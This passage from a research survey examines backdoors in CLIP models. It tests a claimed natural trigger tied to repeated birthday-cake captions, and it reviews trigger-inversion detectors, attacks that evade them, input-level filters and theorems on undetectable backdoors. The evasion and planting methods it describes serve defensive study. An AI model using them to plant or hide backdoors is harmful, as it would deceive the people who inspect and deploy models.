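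The wording of the prompts may also matter. If the ordinary classes use prompts such as "a photo of a candle", they share words with "a photo of great white shark", so a pattern that moves images towards the shark prompt could also move them towards the others. The cake caption is a longer sentence with a different form, so a pattern that moves images towards it may move them less towards the other prompts. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

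A simple improvement would be to add harder rival captions, such as "a birthday cake", "a drawing of a cake" and "candles shaped like numbers". If the trigger still led to the exact caption from CC3M, the model would have to be responding to more than the general idea of a cake.

### What the shark control can't show

The control and the main search had different targets and different starting points. One started from a picture of what it was meant to find, and the other from random values. Either difference could explain the gap between 98.92% and 45.37%.

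The starting point could easily matter this much. The two shark runs had the same target but differ by 32 percentage points, so the random start alone seems to have a large effect. A picture of a shark would be a far better starting point than noise. Starting there might produce a small piece of shark, perhaps a fin, that works on most images, like the airplane wing that Neural Cleanse sometimes seemed to recover.

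The recovered cake pattern might be the same sort of thing. CLIP has learned what birthday cakes look like, and a picture of a dog with a piece of cake pasted over it does contain some cake. Huang and colleagues give no score for the cake image before optimisation, which would show how much the search added, or for a model that never saw the caption, which would show how much the repeated data added.

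Even if the repeated data did cause the result, the case wouldn't show that trigger inversion can discover an unintentional backdoor. Huang and colleagues took both the caption and the starting image from the training data, which an inspector with only the weights wouldn't have. DECREE and SEER don't need the caption, so either might detect an anomaly involving cakes, but nobody seems to have published a test of them on the OpenCLIP model.

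### Did the OpenCLIP model see the cakes?

The cakes turned up in CC3M, but the OpenCLIP model was trained on Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a different dataset from the same group at Google. According to the documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Conceptual 12M*, the creators meant the two datasets to be disjoint, although about 63,000 image links appear in both.

The overlap with CC12M is about 1.9% of the links in CC3M. A random overlap of that size would include about 15 of the 798 cakes, but the overlap probably isn't random, because pictures in a series often come from one website. CC12M could therefore contain most of these cakes or none. CC12M could also contain copies from other addresses, or other pictures in the same series that are not in CC3M.

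The caption is also a problem. Its wording in CC3M comes partly from how Google's researchers cleaned the data. They started with the descriptions that websites attach to their images and removed names, dates, places and numbers, including numbers that modify a noun (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018, *Conceptual Captions*). This would explain the strange phrase "in the form of number icon". The original descriptions probably said "number 7 icon", "number 30 icon" and so on, one for each age.

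If so, the cleaning turned hundreds of slightly different descriptions into exact copies of one sentence. None of the filters Sharma and colleagues describe removes repeated captions. One of the last steps favours common subjects by keeping a caption only if everything it mentions occurs more than 100 times in the data.

In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) left out most of this cleaning for CC12M. They replaced people's names with a marker but otherwise kept the descriptions, including numbers, as close to the original as possible. The OpenCLIP model may therefore have been trained on "number 7 icon" and "number 30 icon" but never on the exact sentence that Huang and colleagues searched for. The embeddings of these captions are probably close together, so a backdoor learned from one version could still respond to another. But the repeated text would then be a family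 of similar captions, which weakens the case for a backdoor based on one exact sentence.

The trigger worked 6.5 points better on the OpenCLIP model than on Huang and colleagues' own model, which is awkward for them. Their model was definitely trained on data from the dataset with the cakes, although expired links limited the download to 2.3 million of its 3.3 million pairs. The gap could come from differences in training or, with only one result per model, from chance. Still, if the attack needs the repeated caption, one would not expect it to work best on a model whose training data may lack that caption.

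In the project's documentation, Huang and colleagues write that they suspect models trained on Conceptual Captions have learned the cakes as natural backdoors. Their conference poster presents the backdoor in the OpenCLIP model as a finding, but the evidence fits the documentation's more cautious claim better.

Someone could answer part of the question without training or running a model. Both datasets are public lists of links and captions, so searching CC12M's captions for birthday cakes, candles and numbers would show whether the series is there. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the documentation links to a file containing a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each CC12M image. Anyone who still has the cake pictures from CC3M could compare fingerprints to find exact duplicates, though this would miss copies that a website had resized or recompressed.

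### Which experiments would settle it?

The easiest test would be to swap the starting points. Researchers could start the shark search from a shark picture with the mask at 1 and the cake search from random values, running each several times. If the shark reached 95%, the original control would provide little evidence about backdoors. If the cake still did far better from both starts, the gap would have to come from the target itself, although the easier rivals could still explain part of it.

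A second test would leave out the optimisation. The researchers would fill the final mask with the matching part of the original cake picture and measure the ASR, then do the same with a cake picture from another source. If only the original picture had a high ASR, the result would be ambiguous, because a model with this backdoor should respond to its own training images. A high ASR for both pictures would suggest that the model is recognising cakes in the ordinary way.

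Researchers also need to run the same patterns and searches on models that were not trained on the series. Suitable models are easy to get, since OpenCLIP's code lists separate ResNet-50 models trained on CC12M, OpenAI's private data and YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. The YFCC15M model is the better reference because its architecture and amount of data are similar. Researchers can also search the dataset's captions for the cakes, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with the private data.

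The search will probably find a working pattern in a clean model too, so the useful comparison is the size of the pattern. If the CC12M model needs a mask of 1,000 and the YFCC15M model needs 6,000 for the same success rate, training has made the cake caption unusually easy to trigger in the CC12M model. Similar sizes would suggest an ordinary weakness. OpenCLIP also publishes many models with other architectures, which would help establish the normal range of sizes.

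Retraining would give the strongest evidence of whether the cakes caused the backdoor. Huang and colleagues already train CLIP on CC3M, so they could remove the 798 pairs, train again from the same random starting weights and repeat the search. A fall in ASR from 92% to 20% would mean the cakes were the cause, while an ASR still near 92% would rule them out. A third version could keep all the pictures but give each a differently worded caption, to test whether exact repetition of the caption matters or only the number of cakes. Each version would need several training runs, because models trained on the same data differ by chance.

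This would settle the question only for the CC3M model. For the OpenCLIP model, someone would have to find the relevant pairs in CC12M and then train on a dataset about four times as large. The smaller experiment seems the obvious place to start, since a negative result would make the claim about OpenCLIP hard to defend.

### A trigger-like weakness in OpenAI's CLIP

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the birthday-cake result. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later report, but it concerns OpenAI's official CLIP model. It cites Huang and colleagues' work as a way of cleaning datasets and doesn't discuss the cakes.

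The paper's method, AMDET, looks for backdoors in the text encoder, where the trigger is a word or phrase in the input text. A text encoder computes one vector for each token, meaning each word or fragment of a word. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger makes all these vectors similar, because the other tokens' attention shifts to it. AMDET therefore inserts a free vector v at the start of many prompts and optimises it to minimise

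$$L(v) = -L_{\text{alike}} + \lambda L_{\text{same}} + \gamma L_{\text{anchor}}$$

The first term favours a v that makes the vectors within each prompt similar. The second penalises similarity between a prompt's output with v and its output without v. The third penalises similarity to the output of a trusted model for the same input. The search needs 4,000 prompts but no target, much like DECREE's search on images.

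The search also found a vector with this effect for OpenAI's own text encoder. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues loaded the vector into an image generator, the generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described. They call the vector a natural backdoor feature and compare it to a universal adversarial perturbation.

This claim differs from the one about the cakes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't trace the vector to any repeated text in the training data, and it needn't correspond to any word a user could type. The vector is good evidence that a widely used encoder has a trigger-like weakness, which fits what other researchers found in clean image encoders, but it doesn't show that repeated web data creates backdoors.

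AMDET's test for telling planted backdoors from natural features may be more useful here. It varies v slightly in two directions and measures how the loss changes. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor, but is irregular around a natural feature. AMDET therefore measures the curvature at many points and reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of the values are positive, as they would be in a bowl.

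The filter reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues lowered the requirement to 60% in one test on CLIP, AMDET caught every backdoored model, but only 63.4% of its alarms were correct. At 80%, it caught 97.3% of the backdoored models, and 75.7% of its alarms were correct. Raising the requirement to 90% increased the share of correct alarms only to 78.4%, and AMDET missed about a tenth of the backdoored models.

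The same measurement might work on the cake trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the smooth bowl to training that explicitly optimised the model's response to the trigger. Training on hundreds of repeated pairs could have a similar effect, even if nobody intended it. An accidental weakness should look irregular instead. The filter has been tried only on text encoders, so researchers would first need to check whether it can distinguish planted image triggers from adversarial patches.

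## Which backdoors does trigger inversion miss?

An inspector who finds no working trigger can conclude that the model is clean only if the search would have found any backdoor that was there. Every search relies on assumptions about what the trigger looks like and which part of the model holds the backdoor, and some backdoors violate them.

### Triggers that one pattern can't copy

No single pattern can reproduce a warp, so the search has to activate the backdoor in some other way. How often this works depends on the method. The table breaks down the results of Jindal and colleagues by attack, showing in how many of ten prompt-tuned CLIP models each method picked out the right target class:

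| Attack | Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Pixel Backdoor | CLIP-Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP-Prompt | Faint noise over the whole image | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Blended | Visible pattern over the whole image | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| SIBA | Faint changes to 3% of pixels | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Pixel Backdoor detected all four WaNet classifiers in Tao and colleagues' tests, but here it found the target in only two of ten models. Success against a warp in one type of model is therefore weak evidence that the method will work in another. CLIP-Inspector also did worst on WaNet, though with only ten models per attack, the difference between eight and ten successes could be chance.

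WaNet applies the same warp to every picture, but other attacks on image classifiers generate a different trigger for each input, as Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. A search for one shared pattern could still succeed if all these triggers activate the same neurons. The main tests of SEER, InverTune and CLIP-Inspector don't include such an attack, so it's unclear how well these methods would work against one.

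The trigger could also be something that belongs in the picture, such as an umbrella or snow on the ground. Jindal and colleagues call these semantic triggers. They say that CLIP-Inspector is untested on semantic triggers, and that nobody has yet demonstrated an attack on CLIP that uses them.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) come close to a demonstration in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, where they fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with printed objects as triggers. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.45% on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 99.80% on a subset of ImageNet. But a printed object looks much the same in every picture, whereas umbrellas vary in colour, shape and angle.

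Even a successful search would be hard to interpret here. If a search for "a rainy day" returns something like an umbrella, an attacker may have planted it, or CLIP may just have learned that people carry umbrellas in the rain. Printed words raise the same difficulty, because a word in a picture can override everything else in it without any backdoor training. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that this kind of attack succeeds about 95% of the time.

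### Backdoors outside the image encoder

Encoder checks such as SEER and DECREE would miss BadCLIP-Prompt because its encoders are identical to those of the public CLIP model.

Bai and colleagues tested a version of their attack without the small network that adapts the prompts, so the attacker learns only a trigger and a few fixed prompt vectors. The attack success rate was still 95.31% on the classes used in training, compared with 99.52% for the full attack. On new classes it was only 2.21%, compared with 99.02%. The backdoor therefore needs the small network to generalise to new classes, but if a customer uses a fixed list of classes, a few prompt vectors are enough to hold a backdoor.

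In both cases, a customer who compares the encoder's files with the official release would find that they match exactly. The remedy is to run the search on the complete classifier, as CLIP-Inspector does.

A trigger can also be in the text, where an image search won't find it. An inspector would need a separate search, similar to TIJO or AMDET.

### Attackers who expect an inspection

Bai and colleagues tested their attack against Neural Cleanse on Caltech101, and the backdoored model passed with an anomaly index about as low as the clean model's. Theirs is another paper that states the decision rule backwards; a low index means the model passes. The result is unsurprising, since Neural Cleanse looks for small triggers and this one covers the whole image. The trigger still worked on more than 99% of images.

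DECREE depends on triggered images having nearly identical embeddings, which an attacker can try to avoid. On two large encoders, DECREE failed to detect the stealthier attack mentioned earlier. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, Drupe, that makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. This should weaken the signal DECREE relies on, but the paper says only that Drupe complicates detection and doesn't test DECREE against it.

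The most detailed test of an attacker who knows the inspection method is the adaptive version of BadCLIP-Prompt, which Jindal and colleagues designed to resist CLIP-Inspector. They made one such model for each of their ten datasets:

| Dataset | ASR of attacker's trigger (%) | ASR of recovered trigger (%) | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 64.11 | 67.29 | 11.20 |
| DTD (textures) | 63.04 | 31.54 | 6.86 |
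| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 52.38 | 67.77 | 1.66 |
| FGVC (aircraft) | 93.04 | 58.50 | 6.32 |
| Food101 | 56.35 | 95.02 | 13.32 |
| ImageNet | 71.68 | 98.83 | 11.67 |
| Flowers102 | 69.33 | 94.04 | 11.91 |
| OxfordPets | 37.26 | 56.54 | 10.62 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67.73 | 97.17 | 12.04 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 65.80 | 30.96 | 8.97 |

Jindal and colleagues count eight of the ten models as detected. They exclude EuroSAT because its score is below the cutoff of 2, and UCF101 because the recovered trigger worked on less than half of the images. The recovered trigger for DTD also worked on less than half, so applying the same rule to DTD would reduce the count to seven.

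The attacker's trigger became much less reliable, with an average ASR of 64% compared with 99% for the ordinary attack. On classes that weren't used in training, its ASR fell to 48%. In seven of the ten models, the recovered trigger worked more often than the attacker's. The two rates come from different test images, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the adaptation seems to have damaged the planted trigger while leaving other patterns that reach the same target.

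Jindal and colleagues conclude that any adaptation that makes detection harder would inevitably harm the attacker's objective. They tested only one adaptation, with one set of parameters, and the harm to the attacker was uneven. On aircraft, the attacker's trigger still worked on 93% of images from the training classes, while the recovered trigger's rate fell to 58.5%, not far above the threshold below which they would have discarded it.

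A 64% success rate may also be enough for an attacker. If they can submit three different photographs, each with an independent 64% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.36³, or about 95%.

Sun and colleagues' second adaptive attack on InverTune is more direct evidence against the claim. It made the planted trigger harder to recover while barely weakening it, although it didn't prevent the repair.

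Choudhary and colleagues built an attack on ordinary image classifiers and tested it against Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and FeatureRE, which searches for triggers in a model's internal features. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, these methods had an average advantage of 0.12 in distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If half the models are backdoored, an advantage of 0.12 means being right 56% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on at least 93% of images for every type of model. Clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 8.5 points.

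*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) reports an attack with high success rates and a negligible loss of accuracy. Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, another inversion method, were among the defences that failed to neutralise it without making the model unusable. The attack redirects images from one chosen class, whereas Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger works on images of every class.

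Neither group attacked CLIP or tested CLIP-Inspector. Still, evasion seems unlikely to always require a large trade-off for CLIP when it can require only a small one for classifiers with similar architectures. Jindal and colleagues have shown only that one reasonable attempt required a large trade-off.

### Tasks with similar classes

CLIP-Inspector's three wrong verdicts on the original 50 models came from the aircraft, texture and satellite datasets. The clean models for these datasets were 32%, 50% and 48% accurate on classes they hadn't been tuned for, while those for every other dataset were at least 69% accurate. The three datasets account for 15 of the 50 models, so if the errors had fallen at random, the probability of all three coming from these datasets would have been about 2%. Jindal and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, but it is probably real.

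A likely reason is that similar classes have similar scores, so a faint pattern can push many images from one harmless class to another. Several classes then look easy to reach, and the backdoor's target no longer stands out.

Jindal and colleagues reply that a model with such poor accuracy would not be worth backdooring. This argument is unconvincing for two of the three datasets. The clean satellite model was 91% accurate and the texture model 76% on the classes they had been tuned for. A customer who needed only those classes might well use either model, and would have reason to want it inspected.

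### Inspectors without the weights

Gradient-based inversion requires the model's weights, which customers don't have when they use a model through a supplier's online service. They can instead check each image as it arrives. Two methods from 2026 do this using only the embeddings the model returns.

BackdoorIDS divides an image into 256 squares, covers them one after another in random order, and embeds the image at each stage. The embedding of a clean image should change gradually as more of the content is covered. If the image has a trigger, the embedding should hardly change at first, because the trigger outweighs everything else, then jump once enough of the trigger is covered. BackdoorIDS groups the embeddings by distance and flags the image if they form more than one cluster.

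The method needs no clean reference images and no training. Huang, Li and colleagues tested it on CLIP models with a BadCLIP-Dual backdoor, using ImageNet pictures of which 5% had the trigger:

| Image encoder | Triggered images caught (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | ASR before and after (%) | Clean accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.08 | 28.38 | 99.61 → 6.92 | 57.48 → 42.49 |
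| ViT-B/32 | 95.84 | 25.76 | 99.99 → 4.12 | 61.39 → 46.92 |

The clean accuracy falls by about 15 points because every flagged clean image counts as an error. Out of 1,000 images in the ResNet-50 test, 50 would have the trigger. The method would catch about 47 of them but also flag about 270 clean images, so around 85% of its alarms would be false. That share would be higher in a service where triggered images are rarer. The check takes about 0.2 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. On the ViT-B/32 model, the method stopped working when JPEG compression lowered image quality below 40 out of 100.

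CLIPGuard (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) tries to remove the trigger instead of rejecting the image. It covers the image one grid cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. In the areas where the embedding moves most, it separates the image into regions, removes each candidate region and fills the gap with plausible background. If this changes the embedding a lot and lowers the image's similarity to the texts it matched best, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repaired image.

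Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy first tested CLIPGuard on four kinds of backdoor, including patches, blended patterns and printed objects. The average attack success rate fell from 98.41% to 3.22% on STL-10 and from 98.07% to 4.18% on the ImageNet subset. Clean accuracy fell by about six points on STL-10 and under four on the subset. Against BadCLIP-Dual, the attack success rate fell to 3.34% on STL-10 and 2.13% on the subset. With the recommended grid, the method takes 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and nearly a second on the larger ImageNet images.

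Two of these results are puzzling. The ImageNet subset has only ten classes, chosen because they are easy to tell apart, yet the average clean accuracy without a defence was 58%, which is more typical of the full 1,000 classes. CLIPGuard also reduced the ASR of blended triggers to about 6%, although these triggers cover the whole image, leaving no single region to remove. Replacing part of such a trigger may weaken it enough, but the paper doesn't test this.

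Both methods need less access than inversion, but they still need embeddings, so they wouldn't work on the many services that don't return them, such as those that return only a label. They also seem poorly suited to BadCLIP-Prompt, whose trigger hardly changes the image embedding.

These methods examine inputs rather than the model itself, so a customer can't use them to decide whether to accept a model before deployment. There may be no triggered image to examine until the attacker sends one. The methods also have to run on every image for as long as the service is in use. However, they don't need to reconstruct the trigger, because an attacker has to submit it to use the backdoor. This could make them useful against triggers that inversion can't recover, including those that differ from image to image.

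### What cryptography rules out

Better searches may fix some of these failures, but not all. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to find efficiently if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

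Later work extends the result to other models, including *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), the paper of Choudhary and colleagues, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026). Each theorem has its own assumption and covers particular models:

| Result | Assumption | Models covered | What the inspector has |
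|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | One-way functions exist | Any classifier | Only the model's answers |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Weights and training data |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU result | Sparse PCA is hard | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | Weights and training data |
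| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Networks that even an honest developer obfuscates after training | Weights |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA is hard | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | None for undetectability; lattice problems for the attacker's advantage | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer, limits on how later layers stretch distances, and whole-number inputs | Weights |

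A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points with many dimensions. Sparse PCA here means deciding whether random data vary slightly more along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Its hardness follows from a conjecture that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that the rewritten forms of two programs that behave identically can't be told apart. These hardness assumptions are unproved, and a fast enough algorithm for one of the problems would remove the guarantee that depends on its hardness.

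The first theorem is the most direct obstacle to trigger inversion. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient search can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs, even if the searcher has the weights. Any pattern that activated the backdoor would produce such an input. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the mechanism, and Eggen and colleagues note that someone who examines the weights could easily discover it. In a model that is supposed to have CLIP's standard architecture, the mechanism should stand out. An inspector might then know that the model has a backdoor without being able to recover the trigger.

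The second theorem rules out any search that succeeds noticeably more often on backdoored models than on clean ones, because such a search could tell them apart. A search may still find working patterns, but it must do about equally well on clean models, so finding one doesn't tell the inspector whether anyone planted a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, in this construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs even stronger than the attacker's.

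The models in these two white-box results from 2022 have a random first layer that training never changes, whereas CLIP learns all its layers by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The obfuscation result compares a backdoored model with a clean one that is also obfuscated, and developers don't normally publish CLIP in obfuscated form. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, but it doesn't pull images towards a chosen text.

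The theorem by Choudhary and colleagues has the setting closest to CLIP, because it covers pretrained networks, including Vision Transformers. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has noise added to its weights, rather than with the original clean model. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noisy model classifies every image exactly as the original does, so a sound detector would have to classify it as clean.

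The answer holds for a detector that must never reject a clean model. But the theorem doesn't rule out recognising weights that look as if someone has added noise to them, so a cautious customer could refuse any model with such weights. The theorem also describes the limit of arbitrarily wide layers, so it gives no error rate for a particular encoder. Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their own backdoor is undetectable.

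The theorems undermine the hope that some future search will find every backdoor in every model, but they don't imply that ordinary backdoors are well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectability. The successes of DECREE, SEER and CLIP-Inspector are consistent with this.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also consider defences that work without detection. One averages the model's answers over copies of the input with random noise added. If the noise is large compared with the change that activates the backdoor, that change barely affects the average. But the customer has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and more noise makes the model less accurate on clean inputs. An attacker who knows the noise level can also prepare a larger trigger.
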